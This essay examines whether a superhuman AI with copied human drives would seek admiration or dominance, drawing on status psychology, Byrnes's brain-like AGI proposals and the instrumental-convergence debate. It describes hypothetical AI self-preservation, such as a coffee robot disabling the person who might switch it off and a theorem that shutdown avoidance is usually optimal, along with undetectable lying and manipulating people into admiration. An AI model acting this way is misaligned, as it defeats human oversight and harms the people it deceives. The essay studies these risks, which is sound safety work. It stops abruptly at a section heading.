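# Status-Seeking and Dominance Drives in a Superhuman Artificial Agent

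## Why status motives matter in a humanlike artificial agent

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, and it brings deference, attention or first access to resources. In a meeting, for example, people wait to hear the senior engineer's opinion before giving their own. Most people want some status, and a few want a great deal. This desire has become a topic in artificial intelligence (AI) research because some researchers hope to make very capable machines safe by copying human social motives, such as sympathy and helpfulness, into them. In people, the desire for status is closely linked to these motives, so copying them may copy it too.

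Suppose a surgeon craves admiration. He wants difficult cases, conference invitations and letters from grateful families, and he is sometimes tempted to understate his complication rate. Much of the time the craving does his patients no harm, because the surest way to win admiration is to operate well. When he does think of cheating, other people deter him. The anaesthetist saw the operation, and a rival at the next hospital would love to find a mistake in his published figures. Patients can go elsewhere, and a court can end his career if he lies about a death. Usually the prospect of being caught is enough to stop him.

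An agent with the same craving for admiration, but which nobody can check, could write records that no auditor could fault and ruin a rival's reputation before the rival had opened the figures. No court could enforce a judgment against it. Operating well might still be the easiest way for it to win admiration, but its patients would then be well treated only by luck. The agent could also win admiration by manipulating the admirers, and no colleague, rival or judge could make that the worse option for it.

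The agent has power, which the surgeon lacks. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, whether or not anyone admires or fears one for it. A technician who can shut off a town's water has power even though hardly anyone there knows her name, while a retired tennis champion has status but no such power. A superhuman agent is an artificial agent powerful enough to win any contest with humans, alone or combined, if it chose to compete. An adult arm-wrestling a four-year-old is in a similar position, because the child can win only if the adult lets her.

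Steven Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*). His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) includes a long dialogue between his pessimistic and optimistic sides. The pessimist grants that a wish for approval can "wring some cooperation out of groups of people with comparable power", since such people can catch and shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A sufficiently capable agent could think of lies with no plausible chance of discovery, and the pessimist says nothing would then hold it back. This argument relies on one man's introspection, and Byrnes warns that he may not be typical, so it explains the worry better than it supports it.

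### Copying human motives on purpose

Most software doesn't want admiration. The explanation for why anyone would build a machine that does depends on Byrnes's view of how motivation works in the brain.

Byrnes starts with innate drives, the built-in sources of reward or displeasure from which learned desires grow. A baby doesn't have to learn to dislike hunger, but it does have to learn where food is kept and, later, how to earn money to buy it. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) explains that wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because a person develops that goal only after a great deal of learning.

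The reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad and so shapes what the system comes to want. When a dog learns to sit for a biscuit, the reward function is whatever in the dog makes biscuits count as good. In humans, on Byrnes's account, the innate drives make up the reward function. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch during life (the cortex and several other regions, over 90% of the volume) and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning by sending it rewards. In an example he calls oversimplified, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run vaguely similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel ends up burying nuts and the human chasing social status largely because their brainstems reward different things. Similarly, in machine learning, the same algorithm will get good at chess or at Go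 depending on what the programmer rewards.

The idea of an innate drive for status is oversimplified, partly because the hypothalamus has no concept of popularity. People learn that concept during their lives, so whatever evolution wired in must respond to some simpler signal, and status-seeking must grow out of it. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) proposes an innate drive to feel liked and admired, which he considers closely related to the wish for status but distinct from it. He argues from everyday observations. Small children crave admiration even when it does them no discernible practical good. He would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for his career. And people differ in the strength of the craving much as they differ in sensitivity to pain,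 with some psychopaths apparently lacking it almost entirely. These observations are not experiments, and a determined sceptic could explain them by early learning. A drive for admiration also doesn't cover everything that people call status-seeking. In a comment under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes traces prestige (rank that others grant out of admiration) and dominance (rank that others yield out of fear) mainly to separate drives.

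Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI whose learning and motivation work much as they do in a human brain. It would resemble a new employee who arrives knowing nothing about the firm, works out how it runs, notices problems nobody asked her to look for, and keeps learning for years. Byrnes expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later than that.

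If somebody does build such an agent, its programmers can write whatever reward function they like. Byrnes sees two broad options. Designers could pick a goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make the machine pursue exactly that. He calls this "controlled AGI" and has grown pessimistic about it. Or they could build a "social-instinct AGI" by reverse-engineering the circuits behind human social and moral feeling, editing them, installing the edited version, and giving the machine suitable experience to learn from. The designers would not know in advance, in any detail, what the machine would want. Their confidence would rest on knowing the process that produced its wants, roughly as one might trust a decent person without being able to predict her plans.

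Byrnes proposes an edited copy of human drives. He would probably leave out schadenfreude, rage, teenage rebellion and lust for power, among other things, and his *Notes* add bloodlust and status-seeking to the list. He would keep sympathy and the pleasure people take in the approval of those they care about. But he also traces a good deal of status-seeking to that pleasure in approval, so a drive he wants to remove may have the same source as one he wants to keep.

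### Why look to humans at all

Despite that list of deletions, Byrnes defends using humans as a source of motives for AGI. He argues that if humans can act in ways that lead to a good future, then AGIs that are sufficiently like humans probably can too. If humans can't, the future is lost whatever anyone builds. So it makes sense to suppose that humans can, and to find out how their better motives arise.

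The dilemma is harder to escape than it looks, but much depends on what "sufficiently" means. Everyone who has done good did it among other people who could object, resign, sue or vote, so the human record shows what human drives lead to among near-equals. An agent might have exactly the same drives but no near-equals around it. Byrnes is well aware of this, and it is the main concern of the pessimist he imagines on his shoulder. He adds that some humans are making the problem worse while others help, so it matters a great deal which humans the designers copy.

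Developers don't have to give an agent humanlike social drives. *Two subsystems* sorts possible drives by whether general intelligence needs them. Curiosity is probably necessary, at least early in training, but social drives, including the drive for status, are not. Byrnes's main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science and carry out elaborate plans even though their social instincts differ sharply from other people's. Because human social drives are also hard to understand, he expects developers to leave them out by default. He expects them to use cruder drives instead, such as a drive to increase a bank balance, and he thinks that would end worse.

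A machine would have a status drive because somebody put it there, either knowingly or while copying something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, similarly argued that humans with low status may come to hate those above them because evolution built that response into them, but a program that detects its own low status won't respond this way unless its design includes the response.

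Findings about people or animals therefore apply to an artificial agent only if designers have copied the relevant human circuits, or something that works like them, into an agent that learns as brains do. There is little reason yet to predict that they will. Nobody fully understands how the circuits work, and the underlying picture of the brain is disputed. Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) names Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch. The assumption is still useful, because if developers do follow the social-instinct route, they will need to know beforehand what a drive for status would do.

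According to Byrnes, the language models behind today's chatbots get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would develop its desires from an explicit reward function. He holds that one cannot extrapolate from language models to brain-like AGI. The distinction is less clear than this because developers also train language models with rewards. But the claims about an innate status drive concern the hypothetical brain-like AGI, so a chatbot that flatters its user neither confirms nor refutes them.

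### Outside the human range

Byrnes warns that even if the copying went well, the result would fall far outside the human range. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community. It might have ten times as many simulated neurons as fit in a skull, and it might think much faster. Silicon chips run about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if programmers were ten thousand times worse than the brain at running things in parallel, a machine could get through twenty years' worth of experience in about a week. The copy would also almost certainly be partial. He suggests that researchers can realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for most of human social behaviour.

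The agent will fall outside the human range in some respects, so a safety argument cannot simply assume it will behave as people do. Designers need a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce motives, which Byrnes says would fill a textbook that nobody has written. Greater intelligence offers no obvious help, since he sees no clear link between intelligence and goodness among people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, were both brilliant, but Noether was by all accounts kind and Shockley was, in Byrnes's opinion, thoroughly unpleasant. Even if there were a link, he would hesitate to extend it far beyond the human range.

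The main reason to single out status among the drives that designers might copy is that its effects depend on the social setting. What a wish for admiration leads a person to do depends on who can grant admiration, who can withhold it, and what happens to people who fake their achievements. If those facts change, the same drive will lead to different habits. The social setting may not matter much for some other drives. Hunger, for example, works in about the same way whoever else is present.

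A good upbringing would not settle the matter either. People have raised chimpanzees and wolves in loving homes, often with terrible injuries as a result, because affection can only work with the drives an animal has. Even with the right drives and a loving home, the brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes would keep learning after it left, and he expects that in the long run it would settle into whatever habits suited its drives in the world it found. He thinks childhood still matters somewhat, partly because an AGI might act irreversibly or rewrite itself while its early desires were fresh. But an agent whose status drive had been kept modest by kind teachers would go on learning in a world where nobody could refuse it anything.

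### What has to be settled

"Status-seeking" covers a wish for admiration, a wish to inspire fear, and a wish for influence as a means to other ends. These motives would lead a superhuman agent to behave quite differently; for example, an agent that wanted influence only as a means would not want applause for its own sake. According to a popular theory, which Byrnes associates with Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson among others, people make most of their decisions to maximise their future prestige and hide this from themselves. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe, though he accepts that the motive is real and sometimes very strong.

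Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether the limits that keep status-seeking in check among humans would still hold in a superhuman agent. The pessimist thinks they wouldn't, for the reason already given. The optimist looks more closely at the same example. Byrnes feels uneasy about lying even to people who wouldn't particularly mind, and he will happily annoy people in public when he is confident that he's right. Pride in being honest explains both better than fear of getting caught does, and that pride might not need an audience that can punish him. Byrnes ends up thinking that some motives of this sort would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up in a particular way. The pessimist replies that people with unchecked power over others do behave badly, a claim that should be tested with evidence about powerful people rather than by introspection.

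Designers might be able to leave out the status motive and keep the other social drives. Byrnes believes that human social drives are at least partly modular, so that some could be turned down and others up, but he also expects side effects and describes the state of the question as a bit of a mess. Even if designers removed the status motive cleanly, the change might not last. In a world with many developers, Byrnes foresees competitive pressure to replace generous agents with selfish and ruthlessly competitive ones. A laboratory under that pressure might see the drive that another had removed as a useful source of ambition.

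## Prestige and dominance as two ways of having rank

Someone who wants to be admired seeks prestige, the status that others grant freely because they admire a person or hope to learn or benefit from them. Someone who wants to be feared seeks dominance, the status that others yield because they fear harm. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two enormously influential businessmen. Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980, humiliated and punished employees at will, and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." Warren Buffett's influence does not depend on fear. He steers his executives lightly, and business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask for his advice.

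### Paying for lessons with deference

*The evolution of prestige* (2001), by Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, offers an explanation for why people give up attention, favours or the best seat to someone who has no means of taking them. The explanation starts from how much humans learn from one another.

On Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners defer to skilled people in exchange for access to them. Suppose a young man wants to make good bows. He could waste years and a lot of wood working it out alone, or he could copy someone. Copying is easier, so natural selection favoured people who copied, and also people who could tell which bowmaker was the best and copy her in particular. To learn much from her, he needs to sit beside her, ask questions and have her correct his mistakes. Other learners want the same access, and she has no special reason to put up with any of them. So they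 all try to be agreeable by bringing her meat, listening when she talks and taking her side in arguments.

Newcomers can then see whom everyone else is courting, so they don't need to judge the bows themselves. The bowmaker now has rank, though she hasn't threatened anybody. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, people adopt the views of someone like her, and they heed her wishes even when they disagree, to stay in her favour. Her rank lasts only as long as she has something to teach and her admirers find no better teacher.

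Nobody can go back and observe this evolution, so the theory has to be tested by its predictions about people and other animals today. It predicts that people will approach and imitate those with prestige but avoid those with dominance, and that prestige will be rare or absent in animals that learn little by copying. Cheng and colleagues think prestige is probably unique to humans.

### Yielding to avoid a fight

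Dominance has an older explanation, which applies to chickens as well as people. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) explains it using the Hawk–Dove game, a model of two animals that find the same food. A Hawk fights for all of it, while a Dove shares with another Dove but gives way to a Hawk.

Suppose the food is worth 10 points and losing a fight subtracts 30. Two Doves get 5 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 10 and the Dove gets nothing. Two evenly matched Hawks each have an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, for an average of −10. Hawks do better than Doves when Hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles where the two do equally well. With these numbers, a third of the population are Hawks and everyone averages about 3.3 points.

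They could all do better if each pair could settle in advance who would yield. Almost any visible difference can settle it, even who arrived first. If the first to arrive always plays Hawk and the second always plays Dove, nobody fights, and an animal that arrives first half the time averages 5 points. In real groups the cue may be size, age or the result of an earlier fight. The animal that yields still loses the food, but it would lose more by fighting.

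This reasoning depends on both sides losing a lot when they fight. A superhuman agent could fight humans and lose almost nothing, so it could play Hawk every time. It wouldn't need to enjoy anyone's fear to do this, because the players in the game care only about the food.

People seem to recognise dominance very early in life. In studies that Zeng and colleagues review, infants of six to ten months use size and strength to predict who will get a contested object. Before they are a year old, they also appear to expect that if A dominates B and B dominates C, A will dominate C. Adults seldom need physical force to dominate others. For example, a manager who hints at redundancies whenever somebody disagrees with him is using dominance. According to the essay *Social Status*, on the blog Melting Asphalt, dominant people treat deference as their natural right, whereas admirers give it to a prestigious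 person as a gift.

### Who gets their way among strangers

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people can gain rank in human groups by intimidating others. Some hold that groups give rank only to members who seem competent and generous, while others think that coercion determines rank. Cheng and colleagues tested whether both ways of gaining rank could work at once in the same group.

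Researchers put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers, each all male or all female, and gave them a puzzle about a crash landing on the moon. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be for survival. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and a high score would earn every member $5. Afterwards the students privately rated one another on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her".

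The researchers measured influence partly by asking groupmates and outside observers who had it. They also compared each student's private ranking of the 15 items with the group's final ranking. If a student ranked the signal flares fifth and the group ranked them eighth, the difference was three. The researchers added up the differences for all the items, and a smaller total meant more influence.

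Dominance and prestige were almost entirely unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), so students whom the others found intimidating were no more or less likely to be admired. Both correlated with influence as groupmates saw it, at 0.68 for dominance and 0.57 for prestige. Groupmates liked the prestigious students a good deal and neither liked nor disliked the dominant ones. Outside observers thought the dominant students were slightly unpopular.

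When influence was measured by comparing rankings, its correlation with both dominance and prestige fell to 0.17. In this analysis, dominance and prestige together explained 84% of the variation in perceived influence but only 12% in measured influence. Even the 12% figure needs some care, because a student whose private answers happened to be sensible would end up close to the group's ranking without having persuaded anyone.

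There was also very little fear in the room. The average dominance score was 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, and nobody had much power to harm anyone else, so the study probably shows more about pushiness than about fear. Cheng's doctoral thesis, also called *Two ways to the top* (2013), fits this reading. It found that dominant members lowered the pitch of their voices in the first minutes of a meeting, and that prestige had no consistent connection with pitch.

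In a second study, 59 other students watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups while a camera tracked their eyes. High-ranking people should attract attention, because others either hope to learn from them or are watching for trouble. Over the two minutes of video, viewers looked at someone about 1.6 seconds longer for each extra point of rated dominance, and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige. These figures are adjusted for who talked most and who sat in the middle. How much the viewers liked someone made no difference. The result rests on only 12 people in the clips, and eye movements can't show whether a viewer was learning or keeping watch.

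### What raises a person's standing in 14 countries

The students in the moon groups never had to live with one another. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, looked at settled communities. In their study, 2,751 people, mostly students, in 14 countries rated how 240 traits, acts and events would affect a man's or a woman's status and reputation among peers. The list included being physically strong, doing charity work and being nasty to others.

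The researchers then asked four separate groups of Americans what each item suggested about a person. One group judged how able the person was to benefit others, and another judged how willing the person was to do so. A third judged how able the person was to harm others, and a fourth judged how willing the person was to use intimidation for selfish ends.

Durkee and colleagues found that benefits and harms were each associated with higher status when analysed separately. They then put all four measures into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. On a standardised scale, the two measures of benefit had effects between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm had an effect of 0.11 for men and no reliable effect for women, while willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either. They concluded that hurting people without also benefiting somebody doesn't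 reliably raise a person's status.

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies* (2021), objected that the four measures overlapped too much for this model. The traits and acts that one group of raters linked with the ability to do harm were mostly the ones another group linked with the willingness to do it. When two measures are nearly the same, a model has trouble separating their effects, and both can look weaker than they are. The critics reran the analysis, either merging each pair of measures or using only one from each pair, and found effects of 0.04 to 0.26 for harm and 0.74 to 0.87 for benefit. The 0.04 was for women on the merged measure, and its margin of error included zero.

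These numbers don't justify the word "necessary" in the title, at least for women. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2021) kept their original conclusion in *Reply to Cheng et al*. In a longer response, *Status foundations*, they dealt with the overlap in several other ways and again found that benefits mattered more than harm, which the critics had already accepted. The two sides still disagree about whether harm adds a little to a person's status or almost nothing.

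Some of the disagreement comes from what the raters were asked. A boy who takes other children's lunch money looks like a failure if researchers ask about his reputation, which is dreadful, but a success if they record who ends up with the money. The moon study was closer to the second approach, and threats might well win arguments without earning esteem.

Dominance tactics may also stop working. Durkee and colleagues cite research that followed new groups and found that dominance predicted status at first but the effect faded, while the effect of prestige lasted. Cheng's *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* also describes hierarchies based on dominance as less stable. Both findings come from groups whose members could resist or outlast an intimidating person.

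### Are there really two routes?

Durkee and colleagues suspect that dominance often works because it is useful to the group. A village at war may want its strongest and most aggressive man as leader, since he can frighten the neighbours and stop quarrels at home. They cite evidence that people link physical strength with status because they expect strong people to handle conflicts in ways that help the group. If this is the usual pattern, much of what looks like dominance is a kind of competence.

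Cheng and colleagues can reply that dominance predicted influence in the groups that did the moon exercise even after they had allowed for prestige, so the dominant students were not influential just because others took them for experts. But Durkee and colleagues object that the usual questionnaires measure other things along with harm. One standard item asks whether a person tries to control others, which a good organiser might do when short of time.

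Prestige and dominance could also both be reduced to control over resources. A tyrant controls grain, a bowmaker controls knowledge, and people defer to whoever has what they need. Cheng and colleagues answer that such control is a result of high rank rather than a way to gain it. In their experiment, strangers around a table start with equal control over resources, and some still rise in rank. This answer works for the experiment but is less convincing in general, because they themselves count threats to withhold resources as dominance, and the bowmaker could likewise refuse to give lessons.

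A better way to separate prestige from dominance is to ask how people would have fared if they had never met the person they defer to. None of the bowmaker's pupils would be better off, and most would be worse off, whereas the tyrant's subjects would still have their grain. Some cases remain unclear. An employer who can fire people also gave them their wages, but they have since taken on mortgages, so losing the job could leave them worse off than if they had never been hired.

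### A strategy is not a motive

These studies treat prestige and dominance as strategies for getting rank, and Cheng and colleagues say explicitly that they are not types of person. The same teacher may control one pupil with the threat of detention and have the sincere respect of another. But their definition of a strategy includes a person's feelings and motivations as well as their behaviour. For an artificial agent, these feelings and motivations have to be separated from behaviour, because the reward function shapes the agent's goals and the agent then works out for itself how to achieve them.

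A debt collector may frighten people for the commission and hate doing it. He uses dominance without wanting fear for its own sake. A man who enjoys other people's fear, on the other hand, might spend twenty years as a charming and helpful colleague to get a job with staff he can bully.

These studies recorded what others felt about a person, or which traits others said they respected. None measured what the high-ranking people wanted. A student in the moon experiment could have scored high on dominance because he wanted his $5 and thought the rest of the group was slow. Cheng and colleagues also cite a finding by Fast and Chen that powerful people become aggressive when they see themselves as incompetent. Those people may have been protecting their position without wanting to inspire fear.

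The findings about strategies could therefore apply to an artificial agent with no social drives. They require only that people respond to a machine's skill and threats roughly as they respond to a person's. This assumption seems fairly safe for threats, because people have good reason to give way to anything that can hurt them. It is less safe for admiration, since people might use a machine's advice every day without feeling that they owed it deference. Claims about what the agent would want need the much stronger assumption that its designers had copied the relevant human drives.

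### The two drives Byrnes proposes

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that the drive to feel liked or admired, which he later names Approval Reward, leads people to seek prestige. A possible second drive, to feel feared, would reward people when others submit to them and so lead them to seek dominance.

Both proposals have to explain how the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have no learned concepts, could react when a man notices that his colleague Zoe is pleased with him or afraid of him.

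Byrnes's solution begins with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices and the way people walk, which switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". Through learning, the signal also comes on when the man is only thinking about Zoe. For a fraction of a second, it stops his brain from attending to the state of his own body, so any feeling his cortex represents at that moment is likely to be Zoe's, or what he takes to be Zoe's. The brainstem can't understand why she is tense, but it constantly deals with the man's own tension, so it can recognise the feeling and attach a reward or a penalty to it.

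For the first drive, Byrnes proposes a circuit that makes a man feel good when his friend Zoe is pleased, and more so when the encounter seems important. This would produce ordinary compassion. But the circuit fires most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when Zoe is usually thinking about him, so he learns to want her to be pleased with him in particular.

The drive to feel feared would also have to respond to another person's apparent feelings, because Byrnes holds that social instincts can't react directly to anything else, such as what she sees or thinks. It would need to detect signs of fear or submission and treat them as good, and a man with this drive would learn from experience which of his actions produced them. This would be different from spite, which Byrnes derives from the first circuit by reversing its effect when the other person is an enemy. A spiteful man is happy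 if his rival's roof leaks, but a man with a drive to feel feared gets nothing from the leak unless the rival shows him fear or submission.

Byrnes says his confidence drops as the article goes on. He considers the general division of the brain and the crude detectors solid, but he calls the specific instincts "much more new and speculative" and oversimplified at best, though he is hopeful that they are on the right track. These instincts include the drive to feel feared, which he presents only as a possibility.

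The idea that people have an inborn desire for others' submission has some indirect support. Zeng and colleagues argue that humans probably inherited a psychology of dominance from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees and bonobos, whose social lives revolve around rank. That makes it likely that people have an inborn capacity to threaten and to give way, but it doesn't show that they desire submission for its own sake. An ape that wants figs and has learned that threats get them would behave much like an ape that wants submission itself. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to find individuals who keep seeking submission when it brings them nothing else.

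### Three awkward cases

The surgeon who craves admiration might also have a vile temper. The nurses dread him because he shouts and controls their shifts. The junior surgeons dread him too, but they also compete to assist at his operations, so he has both dominance and prestige among them. If he lost his authority over shifts and careers but kept his skill, the nurses would stop hurrying when he came in, but the juniors would still turn up to watch him operate. If he instead injured his hand and kept his authority, the nurses would still hurry, while the juniors would gradually find someone else to learn from. Zeng and colleagues expect such mixtures wherever institutions promote able people and then put them in charge of others.

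A beloved tyrant is harder to classify, because people who fear him may only pretend to admire him. Suppose a general drives out an invader and the country adores him. Zeng and colleagues point out that an admired leader's followers can give him the means to punish the disloyal. Once he has jailed a few critics, neither he nor anyone else can tell how many people in a cheering crowd mean it. His reaction to that doubt is a clue to his motive. If he wants admiration, the doubt should madden him, and he might even send informers to find out what people say about him at home. If he wants fear, forced cheering should satisfy him.

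The last case is a man who threatens people until they praise him. They do it only to avoid harm, so he has dominance but no prestige. He could have either motive. If he likes being feared, the praise proves that they submit to him, and more ridiculous praise is better proof. If he wants admiration, he knows the praise is insincere because he forced it, but he might still enjoy it a little. On Byrnes's account, the drive responds to how people seem to feel, and most people get some pleasure from flattery that they only half believe. A superhuman agent might not have to settle for insincere praise if it could manipulate people into sincerely admiring it.

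An agent that wanted admiration would need minds that could think well of it, and outward deference from people who privately despised it would not be enough. An agent that wanted submission could ignore what people thought of its merits, as long as it could hurt them, they knew it, and they gave way. It would probably still need minds that could fear it, because a drive of the kind Byrnes describes responds to apparent fear. Both agents would therefore need other minds to exist, but the one that wanted submission would have a reason to keep people frightened, while the one that wanted admiration could have everything it wanted and still leave people safe and strong, provided that they admired it.

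## Wanting status for its own sake and wanting power as a means

A debt collector who frightens people only for his commission has an instrumental motive for seeking dominance, because it helps him get something else. A bully who enjoys the fear has a terminal motive, because he wants dominance for its own sake. Much of the dispute about whether machines will try to rule people is about this difference. One side argues that machines will lack the terminal motive, and the other replies that an instrumental motive is enough.

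### The argument that machines won't want to rule

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that they won't in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), which he adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. A year later Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made much the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It has four steps:

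1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
2. People want to dominate others because natural selection favoured that desire in their ancestors.
3. Natural selection did not produce machines, so they will lack the desire unless somebody puts it there.
4. A machine without the desire won't try to rule, however clever it is.

Pinker compares the fear of a takeover to a worry that jet planes will swoop down and seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. He thinks a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

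Zador and LeCun use examples of intelligent animals to argue that seeking dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. The survey is quick, but even one good case would show that an animal can be intelligent without caring about rank. Such a case can't show what an intelligent animal would do if dominating others brought large benefits. A solitary orangutan has hardly any others to dominate, and would get little extra food by doing so.

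Yudkowsky makes a related point about resentment, that a program won't hate those above it unless its design includes that response. He adds that a response that appears only in certain conditions takes more machinery than one that is always present. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs a way to sense cold and a connection between that sensor and its fur. Similarly, a machine that turned bitter only when people looked down on it would need a mechanism that detected its low standing and triggered hatred, which is unlikely to appear by accident.

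A machine could still object to low standing for practical reasons. If the people in charge keep cancelling its projects, it has a reason to want to be in charge, whether or not it minds being looked down on.

### Power as a means to almost anything

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, made this reply in a 2019 online exchange about the *Terminator* article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person nearby will switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Pressing the button makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the best plan includes pressing it, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no desire for power.

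Russell's robot illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave early statements of it. A stamp collector and a cancer researcher could both use more money, and both must stay alive to pursue their goals. Bostrom claims that because such means help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

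LeCun answered that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a fool would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot too strong to worry about retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

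Russell is right on the narrow point that a machine can have a reason to resist people without a drive to dominate them. His opponents' best replies concern how to stop such a machine or what else it might do. But a hypothetical robot can't show how common the problem would be. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, an AI researcher writing as TurnTrout, complains that the debaters missed the question they should have debated, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine learns to seek it.

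### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives that question a mathematical form. It models the world as a finite set of states, like the squares of a board, that an agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that earn the most reward.

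Power, in their sense, is the ability to achieve many different goals. To find how much of it an agent has in a state s, draw a reward function R at random and work out V(s, R), the most reward that the agent could collect from s onwards. Then do the same for every other R and take the average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, is higher for more patient agents. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent gets more patient. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of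 two draws.

The main theorem is about agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes in which such an agent could end up for good, and suppose that relabelling some states would turn B into part of A. Take any reward function and shuffle its scores among the states in every possible way. Let N(A) be the number of shuffles for which A contains a best outcome and B doesn't, and let N(B) be the number for which B contains one and A doesn't. Then

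N(A) ≥ N(B)

as long as the outcomes in A and B share no states with any other outcome that could be best.

For example, suppose an agent can end up in a library, in a garden, or switched off. There are six ways to assign the scores 0, 1 and 2 to these outcomes. Being switched off gets the top score in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. If the agent could choose among 99 places instead of two, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99% of assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game *Pac-Man*. Most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

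Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their theorem concerns optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe, but trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. The theorem also counts every permutation of a reward function equally, although designers don't choose reward functions at random.

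An optimal agent does not always seek power. In one of their examples, a road leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three destinations, and a shorter road leads to only two of the three. The junction has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards the shorter road is optimal two times out of three, because going by the junction is usually a detour. They also don't claim to understand formally when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

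### Which objections survive for a superhuman agent

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do if it pursued them rationally. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards preserving its desires. Whether it would lean towards seeking power is less clear. In a comment on an early draft, Gallow explains that an action which opens up more choices later belongs to more of the possible plans, which favours it, but those plans are also less predictable, which counts against them. He has no idea which effect is stronger in a given decision.

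In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts that the convergence thesis contains some truth but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. A seat on a city council and the keys to a chemistry laboratory, for instance, help with different goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

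A superhuman agent falls within Tarsney's exception, since it would win any contest it entered. If it controlled everything, it could do whatever the council seat or the laboratory would have let it do. Gallow's difficulty is probably smaller too, because a plan to take control leaves less to chance if nobody can stop it. So these objections are weaker for a superhuman agent than for ordinary artificial agents.

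Other critics question what follows even if the agent does want power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it to a country, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere. The comparison is less reassuring if the agent cares about no one. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Opening a second bank account might raise a stamp collector's chance of finishing his collection by one in a billion, but it isn't obvious that this gives him a reason to open it.

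### A humanlike design would have the drive as well

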